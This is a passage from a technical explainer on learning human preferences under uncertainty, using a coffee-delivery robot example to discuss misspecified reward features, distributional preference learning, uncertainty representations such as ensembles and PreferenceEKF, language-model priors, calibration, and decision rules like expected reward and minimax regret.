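decisions, where p_c measures how densely the cases are packed around the threshold. If spill risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738. When there is no uncertainty, p_c is zero and no method can find c.

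The basic result holds under these conditions:

- The observer knows how likely each outcome is, given what the person could see when she decided.
- The person minimises her expected cost, and always considers a right decision better than a wrong one.
- Enough of her decisions fall close to the threshold, on both sides of it.

Laidlaw and Russell partly relax the second condition. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and choose the best rule she can based on those. If the observer knows which information she uses, the same formula applies, under a mild technical condition. If not, the observer may still be able to find c, but this requires a further condition on the possible rules, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer knows only that her rule is nearly as good as the best one, the observer can't identify c even with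 unlimited data.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume a particular kind of planner. The robot's conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. If the owner switches to route B when she thinks the risk is 10%, but she overestimates risks tenfold, the robot will see her switch at a true risk of 1%. It will conclude that she considers a ruined laptop 99 times as bad as a detour, when she actually considers it 9 times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not maximise expected utility, and they leave sequences of decisions to future work.

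### Ten answers and a missing feature

So far, the owner's true preference has been one of the possibilities the robot considers. Suppose instead that someone is sitting on the floor beside route A. The owner likes speed and doesn't worry about her laptop, but she doesn't want hot coffee carried past a person. She values the time saved on route A at 1 and passing the person at −3, so route A scores −2 and route B scores 0. The robot's features are still laptop clearance and speed, and neither measures distance from people.

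The robot asks about the routes on ten occasions, and she says "B" every time. With β = 1, each "B" has a probability of 0.88 under H1 and 0.27 under H2, which multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by 3.275. Starting from even odds, ten answers give

3.275¹⁰ ≈ 142,000

The robot now assigns a probability of 0.999993 to "the person cares about the laptop", which is false. The owner would say "A" by mistake about 12% of the time, but these answers wouldn't correct the robot's belief in the long run, because the odds on H1 would still typically grow by a factor of about 2.3 per question.

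The calculation is correct. H1 and H2 are the robot's only hypotheses, so their probabilities must add up to 1 even if both are wrong. The odds of 142,000 to 1 measure only how much better H1 predicts the answers than H2 does. The true explanation started with a probability of 0 because it wasn't in the hypothesis space, and multiplying 0 by a likelihood always gives 0.

The harm comes later, when the owner puts her laptop away. The two routes are then equally good under H1, so the tiny remaining probability of H2 makes the robot choose the short one and carry the coffee past the person on the floor. The robot also assigns H1 such a high probability that it has little reason to ask first.

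### Small errors in the response model

Even with a complete set of features, the robot can be wrong about how people answer. Suppose the owner would choose B 9,999 times out of 10,000 if every button press registered correctly. With β = 1, that corresponds to a reward gap of 9.2 between the routes. If her finger slips on one press in a hundred and the robot's response model doesn't allow for slips, the robot sees her choose B about 99% of the time and infers a gap of 4.6, half the true value.

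Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this problem in general and prove exact conditions on how far a person's behaviour may depart from the assumed response model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. They conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors. An engineer therefore can't assume that a nearly correct response model will produce a nearly correct reward, although the result doesn't show that a typical departure does much damage.

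Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural scientists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions. Researchers have built response models that include such biases. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong response model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. No model will ever be completely right, so *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much of the model's error has to be removed.

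One could try to learn the response model from data, but learning it together with the reward raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot can't list the hypotheses it lacks, but it can check whether the ones it has predict well. Suppose that after the ten "B"s, the owner moves her laptop next to route B, while the person stays beside route A. Route A is now both short and clear of the laptop, so H1 and H2 both predict "A". If she says "B" five more times, those answers have a probability of about 1 in 42,000 under H1 and 1 in 710 under H2, compared with 1 in 32 if she were tossing a coin.

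With β fixed at 1, the robot would still favour H1 by about 2,400 to 1 and would not detect a problem. If it estimated β from the five new answers instead, the best fit would be β = 0, meaning that she answers at random. But her answers have been perfectly consistent, so the low β is a sign that the robot's model of her is wrong.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use this idea for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In their example, a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for height above the table, and the push also happens to lower the cup. An ordinary learning method concludes that she wants the cup lower. Their method first asks whether there was an easier way to lower the cup by that much:

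estimated β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the easiest push with the same effect))

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, such as 7 for an arm with seven joints. If the actual effort was 4 and the easiest push would have taken 3.5, the estimate is 7. If the easiest push would have taken 0.5, the estimate is 1, and the person probably wasn't trying to lower the cup. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows about, and it learns less from the push when that probability is low.

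Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one version of each task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the new method led to significantly lower regret than the ordinary one. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference, so the caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at the task or at understanding how they wanted it done. That makes sense, because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't tell it what the person was trying to teach.

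*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint distribution over the weights and β, and treats a low β under every set of weights as a warning. It can then stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot spread its belief over all the weights, with low values of β.

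They then repeated the second task with the person starting from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This is the same mistake the coffee robot made, but here a real robot arm made it while using a method designed to detect it. Estimating β from the first ten answers in the coffee example would not have revealed the mistake either, because H1 predicts "B" 88% of the time, which is exactly how often this owner chooses it. The poor fit appears only when something separates the laptop from the person, as moving the laptop did. In the experiment, other demonstrations did not avoid the laptop, and combining all twelve lowered the robot's confidence.

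A robot can also infer a low β when it has the right feature. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, the robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration was to lower the cup to the table immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, and the robot treated this as noise. It identified the right weights clearly only when it combined all the demonstrations.

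Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer hypothesis space makes missing features harder to notice, since some hypothesis will fit almost any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs before all of its hypotheses fail.

### Reward models trained mostly on success

Large neural reward models have very rich hypothesis spaces, but robot data lack the kind of variety needed to train them. In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) examine models that score a robot's performance from a video and the instructions the robot was given. They argue that these models overrate bad behaviour because their training data consist mainly of successes. Laboratories tend to discard failed attempts, and dangerous ones are costly to stage.

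Tian and colleagues tested three models. ReWind learns from successful demonstrations and altered versions of them, GVL prompts GPT-5 to judge the video, and Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on estimates of task progress. The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people at different sites run robots and score the results. They checked how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator, which random guessing would do half the time.

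| Task | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools | 0.52 to 0.62 |

In one extra test, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another video, a robot poured some nuts outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

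If Tian and colleagues are right, the reason is similar to the one for the coffee robot. In a collection of successful attempts, getting closer to the goal and doing the job properly nearly always occur together. A model that rewards only progress fits those videos as well as one that also takes the bowl into account, and another million successes wouldn't distinguish the two.

To test whether examples of failure help, researchers added them to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made no significant difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, but not on tool use. Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. Nobody had such scores, so the researchers had GVL generate ten sets and kept those that agreed with a human evaluator's preference.

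This is decent evidence that examples of failure can help, but it comes from prompting a single model. It doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on failures, or that a lack of them is the main cause of the errors. Models such as GPT-5 have presumably seen many accidents online, but Tian and colleagues argue that these rarely show a robot's mistakes together with human judgments of how bad they were. The errors might also arise because the models can't feel forces or textures, but the human evaluators couldn't feel them either and could still see the faults.

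Some researchers would rather build reward models that report their uncertainty than collect dangerous data. Tian and colleagues answer that estimating that uncertainty is extremely hard with only examples of success. Measuring how often a model wrongly rates behaviour as acceptable requires testing it on behaviour that people would reject.

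## Ways to represent uncertainty over preference models

Suppose the coffee robot does report its uncertainty, as a 50% chance that the person it is serving will choose route B. That number could come from at least three situations, and each calls for a different response.

- **Ignorance.** The robot has just met its owner, who knows what she wants and never presses the wrong button. H1 and H2 each have a probability of 0.5, so "A" and "B" are equally likely. The robot should ask, because one answer will settle the matter.
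- **Noise.** The robot knows its owner well. Her weights are (1, 1), so the two routes are worth the same to her and her answer is a coin toss. Asking would waste her time, and either route will do.
- **Differences.** The robot serves an office it knows well, where half the staff care only about their laptops and half only about speed. It doesn't know who ordered this coffee. Surveying the office again won't help, so it should find out who the cup is for.

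One person's preferences can also vary. An owner might want route B on days when her laptop holds unsaved work and route A on other days.

Asking the same question twice can distinguish these cases. An owner with a firm preference will give the same answer both times, while an indifferent one will repeat her answer only half the time. In the office, each person gives a consistent answer but agrees with a random colleague about half the time. The robot can see this only if its data includes who gave each answer. Otherwise, it can't tell an office of people with firm and opposite preferences from an office of people who don't care.

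Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data would reduce it and *aleatoric* otherwise. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text in place of human experts, instead uses three levels: a single annotator, the pool of annotators, and our knowledge of the pool. A model that correctly predicts an even split in the pool has made no error, even though it can't predict the next label. The paper's measure of the pool's spread still doesn't separate noise in each annotator's labels from differences between annotators, because it describes only the pool's overall mix of labels.

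### When the answers come from different people

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from the pooled answers of many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model's input, including who answered, their instructions and their mood.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, given unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Suppose 60% of the office cares only about speed and gets a reward of 1 from route A, while 40% cares only about laptops and gets a reward of 2 from route B. Route B has the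 higher average reward, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, but the learned reward ranks A higher because 60% of the comparisons favour it. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about a grant for low-income students because most of the students who rate it come from richer families.

Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But in general, no method can recover the average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't record how strongly each person feels. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

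Distributional preference learning replaces each option's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, a network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every option, and the probability that people choose option a over option b is

P(a chosen) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Training fits these distributions to predict the observed choices. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about an option or judge it inconsistently.

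Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic. Raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the data given to the model didn't indicate which was which. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. In the mean-and-deviation version it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values for the combined data suggest that the method detected the mixture, but an r² of 0.53 is hard to interpret by itself, because one version gave it for the combined data and the other for the harmlessness data alone.

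They also used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that raters disagree about, reduced this to 13.4% with the evenly spaced scores. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring by the distribution's average gave a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model, so the gain came from scoring answers by the low end of the distribution.

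The spread is hard to interpret literally because the formula treats the two options' scores as independent, but in the office one person's tastes determine both. If we gave the model the true distribution of scores for each route, it would predict that people choose A 48% of the time, not 60%. To fit the data, it has to learn distributions that differ from the real ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also stress that their method doesn't represent uncertainty due to limited data. A model trained on ten comparisons could output a narrow distribution that is completely wrong.

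### Keeping every utility that fits

The simplest way to represent ignorance is to follow the strict reading of answers and store the set of utilities that remain, without probabilities. With linear rewards, each answer adds one inequality. Suppose the owner's weights are w₁ for clearance and w₂ for speed, and neither is negative. If she prefers B to A, then w₁ ≥ w₂. The robot then finds route C, which has half the clearance of B and the full speed of A. If she prefers C to B, then ½w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁, so w₁ ≤ 2w₂. Clearance therefore matters to her between one and two times as much as speed, which rules out the two extremes, H1 and H2.

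The inequalities take little memory to store, and the robot doesn't need a prior, but it can't recover from mistakes. If the owner picks A over B by mistake the next time, the only possibility left is w₁ = w₂, and another mistake could rule that out too. The set also can't represent a ratio of 1.5 as more plausible than 1.99. Without probabilities the robot can't compute an average reward, so it has to choose a route by some other rule, such as minimising its worst-case regret.

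### Samples and bell curves

A robot that uses probabilities has to store a distribution over a continuous range of weights. It can do this by keeping a few hundred sampled weight vectors, with more of them in more plausible regions. The robot then estimates any probability by counting or averaging over these samples.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm produces such samples by taking a random walk:

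1. Start from any weights w.
2. Propose new weights w′ by making a random change to w.
3. Divide P(D | w′)P(w′) by P(D | w)P(w), where D is all the answers so far.
4. Move to w′ if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and if the move fails, record w again.

The version above works when the walk is as likely to propose a step from w to w′ as a step from w′ to w. The overall probability of the evidence, P(D), is hard to compute, but it cancels out of the ratio. With only H1 and H2, after one answer "B", the walk accepts a move from H1 to H2 with probability 0.27 / 0.88 = 0.31 and always accepts a move from H2 to H1. In the long run, it spends 77% of its steps at H1, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave.

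Sampling can represent a distribution of any shape, but each new answer changes the distribution, so the robot has to rerun the random walk with all the answers included. With thousands of weights, large steps are nearly always rejected and small ones take too long to explore the space. The walk can also get stuck in one plausible region and miss another that is far away.

A Gaussian, or bell curve, is more compact. The robot stores the mean of each weight and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights are correlated. This takes 65 numbers for ten weights, but about 12.5 million for a network with 5,000 weights.

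After an answer, the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the robot has to approximate it. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and centers a Gaussian on them, with a width set by how sharply the probability falls off around them. Suppose the robot's belief about the reward gap R(B) − R(A) starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With β = 1, one answer of "B" moves the mean to 0.40 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.90.

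A single bell curve has only one peak. If the robot assigns high probability only to owner's weights near (2, 0) or (0, 1), the best-fitting curve may be centred halfway between them, at weights to which the robot assigns low probability.

### Beliefs about a whole reward function

All of these representations of weights assume a formula for the reward. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, which lets the robot learn curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a robot arm playing a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. The Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot, while a linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, to allow every possible ranking of the targets.

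Its main assumption is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A function called the kernel sets how similar:

k = exp(−θ × (distance between the features)²)

With θ = 1, the rewards of two trajectories have a correlation of 0.99 if the trajectories are 0.1 apart, but only 0.02 if they are 2 apart. A comparison therefore informs the robot about trajectories near the ones compared and leaves it uncertain about distant ones. Choices reveal only differences between rewards, so Bıyık and colleagues adjust the kernel to fix the reward at 0 at one arbitrary point.

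The robot stores the trajectories from every comparison, an estimated reward for each, and a matrix of how the estimates vary together. After N comparisons the matrix is 2N by 2N, so 60 comparisons give 14,400 entries. Storage therefore grows with the number of answers, whereas a Gaussian over weights stays the same size. Bıyık and colleagues update the matrix with the Laplace approximation, and mention expectation propagation as a more accurate but slower alternative. The method also assumes a small number of features to keep the computation manageable, so someone still has to choose them.

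### Ensembles and dropout

The most common approach for large neural reward models is to train an ensemble of networks and measure how much they disagree. The networks differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes in which comparisons they learn from. The average of their outputs is the predicted reward, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes versions that need less compute because the ensemble members share one pretrained language model and differ only in a small network on top.

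RewardUQ turns the spread into upper and lower bounds on each reward, then combines these into bounds on the probability of a choice. If an ensemble scores route B as 2 ± 0.5 and route A as 0 ± 0.5, the reward gap lies between 1 and 3, and the probability of choosing B lies between 0.73 and 0.95. The spread can be misleading, because two networks might agree on every comparison while one scores everything five points higher. To limit this, RewardUQ adds a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

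Dropout needs only one network. It switches off random units during both training and prediction, so repeated predictions differ. Researchers dispute how well this variation represents ignorance. Some systems instead treat a small gap between two predicted rewards as uncertainty, but this doesn't distinguish an owner who likes both options equally from one whose preferences the system hasn't learned.

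Ensemble members can also agree because of a shared flaw, such as a missing feature. RewardUQ found that model size and initialization affected the results most. It concludes that most earlier systems would have done better with different design choices, especially starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

### PreferenceEKF: a bell curve in fewer dimensions

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which keeps a Gaussian over a neural network's weights but restricts it to a small number of directions in weight space. Networks usually have many more weights than a task requires, so a few hundred combinations of weights may be enough to represent what can be learned from a person's answers. PreferenceEKF estimates the weights with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), a standard method in robotics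 for estimating something hidden from noisy measurements, which here are the person's answers.

1. *Find the directions.* Train the network on eight answered questions for 420 small steps. Discard the first 20 versions of its weights and keep every other one after that, which leaves 200. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, extracts the directions in which these versions vary.
2. *Set the prior.* Describe the network by 200 coordinates, z, with full weights θ = Az + θ*. The matrix A holds the directions and θ* is the last version from step 1. Start with a Gaussian over z centred on zero.
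3. *Ask.* Pick a pair of trajectories, either at random or by drawing 100 networks from the Gaussian and estimating which question would be most informative.
4. *Predict.* Use the current mean to calculate the probability p of one of the two answers.
5. *Update.* Replace the S-shaped response curve with a straight line at that point, then move the mean in proportion to the difference between the actual answer (1 or 0) and p. Narrow the Gaussian and go back to step 3.

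The update has a simple form in one dimension. If the belief about the reward gap has mean m and variance s, the slope of the response curve is h = p(1 − p), and the assumed noise in an answer is V, then

K = s × h / (h² × s + V)

new m = m + K(answer − p)

new s = s − K × h × s

With m = 0, s = 1 and V = 0.07 (the paper's noise setting), a "B" moves the mean to 0.94 and the standard deviation to 0.73. The Laplace approximation gave 0.40 and 0.90 for the same answer. Setting V to 0.25, the variance of a coin toss, would make the filter almost exactly match the Laplace approximation. The paper's lower setting gives more weight to each answer to a close question. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. With too little assumed noise, or too wide a prior, the network improves for a few questions and then gets steadily worse.

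The straight line also means that even a surprising answer barely changes the belief when p is close to 0 or 1, because the slope there is close to zero. If the robot gives "A" a 1% chance and the owner says "A", the push towards a different reward gap is about seven times as strong under the Bradley–Terry model as under the filter. The filter's weaker push protects the robot from accidental answers, but it also makes the robot's confident mistakes harder to correct.

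Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. A program answered the comparisons using the true rewards, and 5 to 15% of its answers were wrong. Each method received 60 answers after the initial eight. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by the probability it assigned to the answers in 3,000 further comparisons.

PreferenceEKF learned significantly faster than an ensemble of five networks, dropout, or a Laplace approximation over the whole network. Its lead over random-walk sampling of only the network's last layer was not significant. In a separate test of scale with five networks per method, PreferenceEKF's final score corresponded to a typical probability of 80% for the correct prediction, compared with 60% for the ensemble. With 100 networks per method, the figures were 77% and 73%, so a large ensemble comes close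 but needs much more computation.

PreferenceEKF's biggest advantage is speed. A run took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling, and was roughly five times faster than the ensemble. PreferenceEKF learns from each answer once, whereas the others repeatedly retrain on all the answers. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods' training to a similar amount of computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn.

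PreferenceEKF also had the lowest calibration error, although an ensemble had a better Brier score. The paper describes this test in one place as covering a single walking task and in another as pooling all the tasks, so it is unclear how broadly the result applies.

PreferenceEKF didn't do significantly better with informative questions than with random ones. Robots trained with the different reward models performed about equally well. None of the methods predicted well on answers from real people recruited online. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd held several conflicting preferences, which a Gaussian with one peak can't represent. They designed the method for a single person but haven't yet shown that it works with a single real person's answers. It is also unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

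### Where the prior comes from

Every method that uses probabilities needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned before the person answers any questions. An engineer with no information might use a Gaussian centred on zero, but this can unintentionally favour some options. In one survey of Swiss travellers choosing between a train, a car and a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro, predictions from such a prior were right 25.8% of the time, compared with 35% by chance, because averaging over all the weights favoured options with extreme times or prices.

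Other people's choices are a better source for the prior. A hierarchical model assumes that each person's weights come from a population-wide Gaussian, and estimates its mean and covariance from earlier users. If 70% of earlier owners cared about their laptops, the coffee robot would start with H1 at 0.7, and one "B" would raise it to 0.88 instead of 0.77. The covariance captures how preferences are related, so if people who protect their laptops tend to protect their phones, an answer about one is evidence about the other. The robot's initial uncertainty about a new user then reflects how much past users differed. A new product has no past users from whom to estimate the mean and covariance.

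*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to fill this gap. People rarely know their own weights, and a language model can't easily guess them, because the numbers have no natural unit. The model therefore estimates trade-offs in money. Given a description of a traveller, Qwen3-32B estimates how many Swiss francs the person would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, one minute counts as much as half a franc, and the program converts this into weights. These weights become the mean of a Gaussian, which the program updates using Bayes' rule as the person makes choices. Where money doesn't fit, the model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead.

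The researchers tested this on seven existing datasets, with 100 people from each. The table gives the percentage of choices the system predicted correctly before it had any data on the person's own choices. They learned the hierarchical prior from 284 to 1,204 other people.

| Choices about | Uninformed prior | Language-model prior | Hierarchical prior | Value of language-model prior, in surveyed users |
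|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 10 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 18 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 12 |

The language model improved accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over the uninformed prior. The last column shows how many people a company would have to survey before a hierarchical prior did better than the language model, measured by log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the option the person chose, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. If accuracy is the measure instead, the company would have to survey at most about six people for every dataset except beer, which would take about 65.

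For Chinese car buyers, the language-model prior had a slightly worse log-loss than the uninformed prior, although it was more accurate. It was equivalent to surveying six users only because hierarchical models fitted to fewer than six were badly overconfident. Information about the individual often added little. On credit cards, giving the model a customer's age, gender and income reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 62.7%. Most of the benefit came from general knowledge, such as the fact that people dislike high interest rates.

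Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each of its estimates. In their test on the Swiss travel data, these ranges were so narrow that the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the system learned as fast as it did with a fixed spread. With the original ranges, the system started out more accurate (66.5% versus 62.5%) but learned little from people's choices. After six choices, its log-loss was 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the fixed spread. Asking the model eight times and using the variation between its answers also gave ranges that were far too narrow, because the answers can be nearly identical and still be wrong.

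The same problem could affect the coffee robot. If a language model sets the probability of H1 at 0.8 and the owner really cares about speed, one "A" is enough to make H2 the more likely hypothesis. If the model sets it at 0.99, it takes three "A"s.

### Checking the probabilities

Calibration tests compare predicted probabilities with what people go on to choose. The most common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, such as those between 60% and 70%, and averages the gaps:

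ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

If a robot predicts "B" with 70% probability 100 times and people choose B in 55 of those cases, the gap in that bin is 0.15. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, coded as 1 for B and 0 for A. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the person picks B and 0.49 if she picks A. Lower scores are better. For methods that give bounds, RewardUQ measures how far the observed frequency falls outside them.

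A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. RewardUQ includes every comparison in both orders, so exactly half of the outcomes are 1, and a model that always predicted 50% would have an error of zero. RewardUQ therefore also counts how often a model is confidently right and how often it is confidently wrong, treating a prediction as confident when the ranges for the two rewards don't overlap.

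A robot can also predict a person's answers well without understanding the person. The robot that inferred the person was worried about a laptop, when they were worried about someone on the floor, would have passed a calibration test on further questions about the same two routes.

Testing a model's estimate of its own ignorance is harder, because nobody can observe ignorance directly. Researchers often use images that many people have labelled, and treat the spread of labels as the truth that a model should predict. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared 14 methods on such data and found that the usual tests rank them differently. A method good at spotting unfamiliar images may be poor at estimating how much its prediction could improve. The paper argues that researchers should first decide what the estimate is for. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), the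 correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55 on two image benchmarks. Preferences might give different results, but designers shouldn't assume that a robot's uncertainty shows where people disagree.

A robot with one owner also has very little data for such tests. Sorting 60 answers evenly into ten bins leaves six in each. Even if the robot's 70% predictions were perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in that bin would typically differ from 70% by about 19 percentage points by chance. Pooling answers from many owners gives more precise estimates, but a robot that is overconfident about half of the owners and underconfident about the rest could still look well calibrated.

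## Choosing an action while unsure what the person wants

Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, a robot needs a rule for choosing a route. When H1 and H2 each have a probability of 0.5, either of the coffee robot's routes could be the wrong one for its owner, and the rule has to weigh those two possible mistakes against each other.

### Expected reward, worst case and regret

The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected reward, which is the average of its rewards under the hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. Route A gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and route B gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so the robot takes B. It would switch to A only if the probability of H1 fell below one third.

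*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this rule amounts to planning with the average reward function. The average of the weights (2, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 0.5), so the robot acts as it would if it knew its owner's weights were (1, 0.5). Its uncertainty therefore doesn't affect what it does, unless it can learn more before committing to an action.

Another objection is that an average can hide a small chance of disaster. Brown argues in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems* that most work on learning from demonstrations has this problem and produces overly aggressive behaviour. The most cautious alternative is to score each action by its worst-case reward, the lowest it would earn under any hypothesis. Routes A and B both score 0, so they tie. A compromise route with a clearance of 0.4 and a speed of 0.4 would earn 0.8 under H1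 and 0.4 under H2. Its score of 0.4 is higher than theirs, although its expected reward of 0.6 is well below B's.

Brown's own methods use risk measures from finance that fall between these extremes. One measure, conditional value at risk, averages the reward over only the worst part of the distribution. Over the worst three quarters of the distribution, A averages 0.33 and B averages 0.67.

Under minimax regret, the robot picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret under a hypothesis is how much reward the robot loses by choosing it instead of the best available action. Route A has a regret of 2 under H1 and 0 under H2, while route B has a regret of 0 under H1 and 1 under H2, so the robot picks B. This rule ignores probabilities, so the robot would still pick B if it were 99% sure that the owner cared only about speed.

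### The zero point and the scale

Worst-case reward depends on where the zero of the utility function is set, and that choice is arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they used worst-case reward. Suppose the robot scores each route relative to route A. A then scores 0 under both hypotheses, while B scores 2 under H1 and −1 under H2, so A has the better worst case. If the robot scores each route relative to B instead, B has the better worst case. Expected reward and regret don't have this problem, because adding the same amount to every route under one hypothesis leaves the differences between routes unchanged.

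Both depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose we multiply H2's rewards by three, so that route A earns 3 under H2, and divide β under H2 by three. The two changes cancel out in the Boltzmann model, so every answer is as likely as before and leads to the same probabilities for the hypotheses. But route A now has an expected reward of 1.5, against 1 for B, so the robot switches from B to A.

| Rewards | Expected reward of A and B | Largest regret of A and B | Choice under both rules |
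|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 0.5 and 1 | 2 and 1 | B |
| H2's rewards tripled, its β divided by three | 1.5 and 1 | 2 and 3 | A |
| H1's rewards halved, its β doubled | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | Tie |

Neither more questions of this kind nor questions about gambles can settle which row is right. Questions about gambles can show that, if H1 is true, a ruined laptop is ten times as bad as a cold cup of coffee, but not how the ruined laptop under H1 compares with a minute's delay under H2. The robot has to assume a common scale to make that comparison.

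Designers often make that assumption implicitly by using one β for every hypothesis. This treats the reliability of someone's choices as a measure of how much is at stake, which can easily be wrong. A person may always pick the blue mug over the green one and still waver for months over a job offer.

Another convention fixes the length of the weight vector. If the length must be 1, H1's weights shrink from (2, 0) to (1, 0), which gives the tie in the last row. Bıyık and colleagues limit the length to at most 1, which narrows the possible scales but doesn't fix one.

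A designer could also rescale the scores under each hypothesis so that the best available option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. That produces a tie here too, but the result depends on which options are on the list. If we add a route that nobody would ever take, scoring −8 under H1 and 0 under H2, the gap between A and B under H1 shrinks to a fifth of its former size, and the robot picks A.

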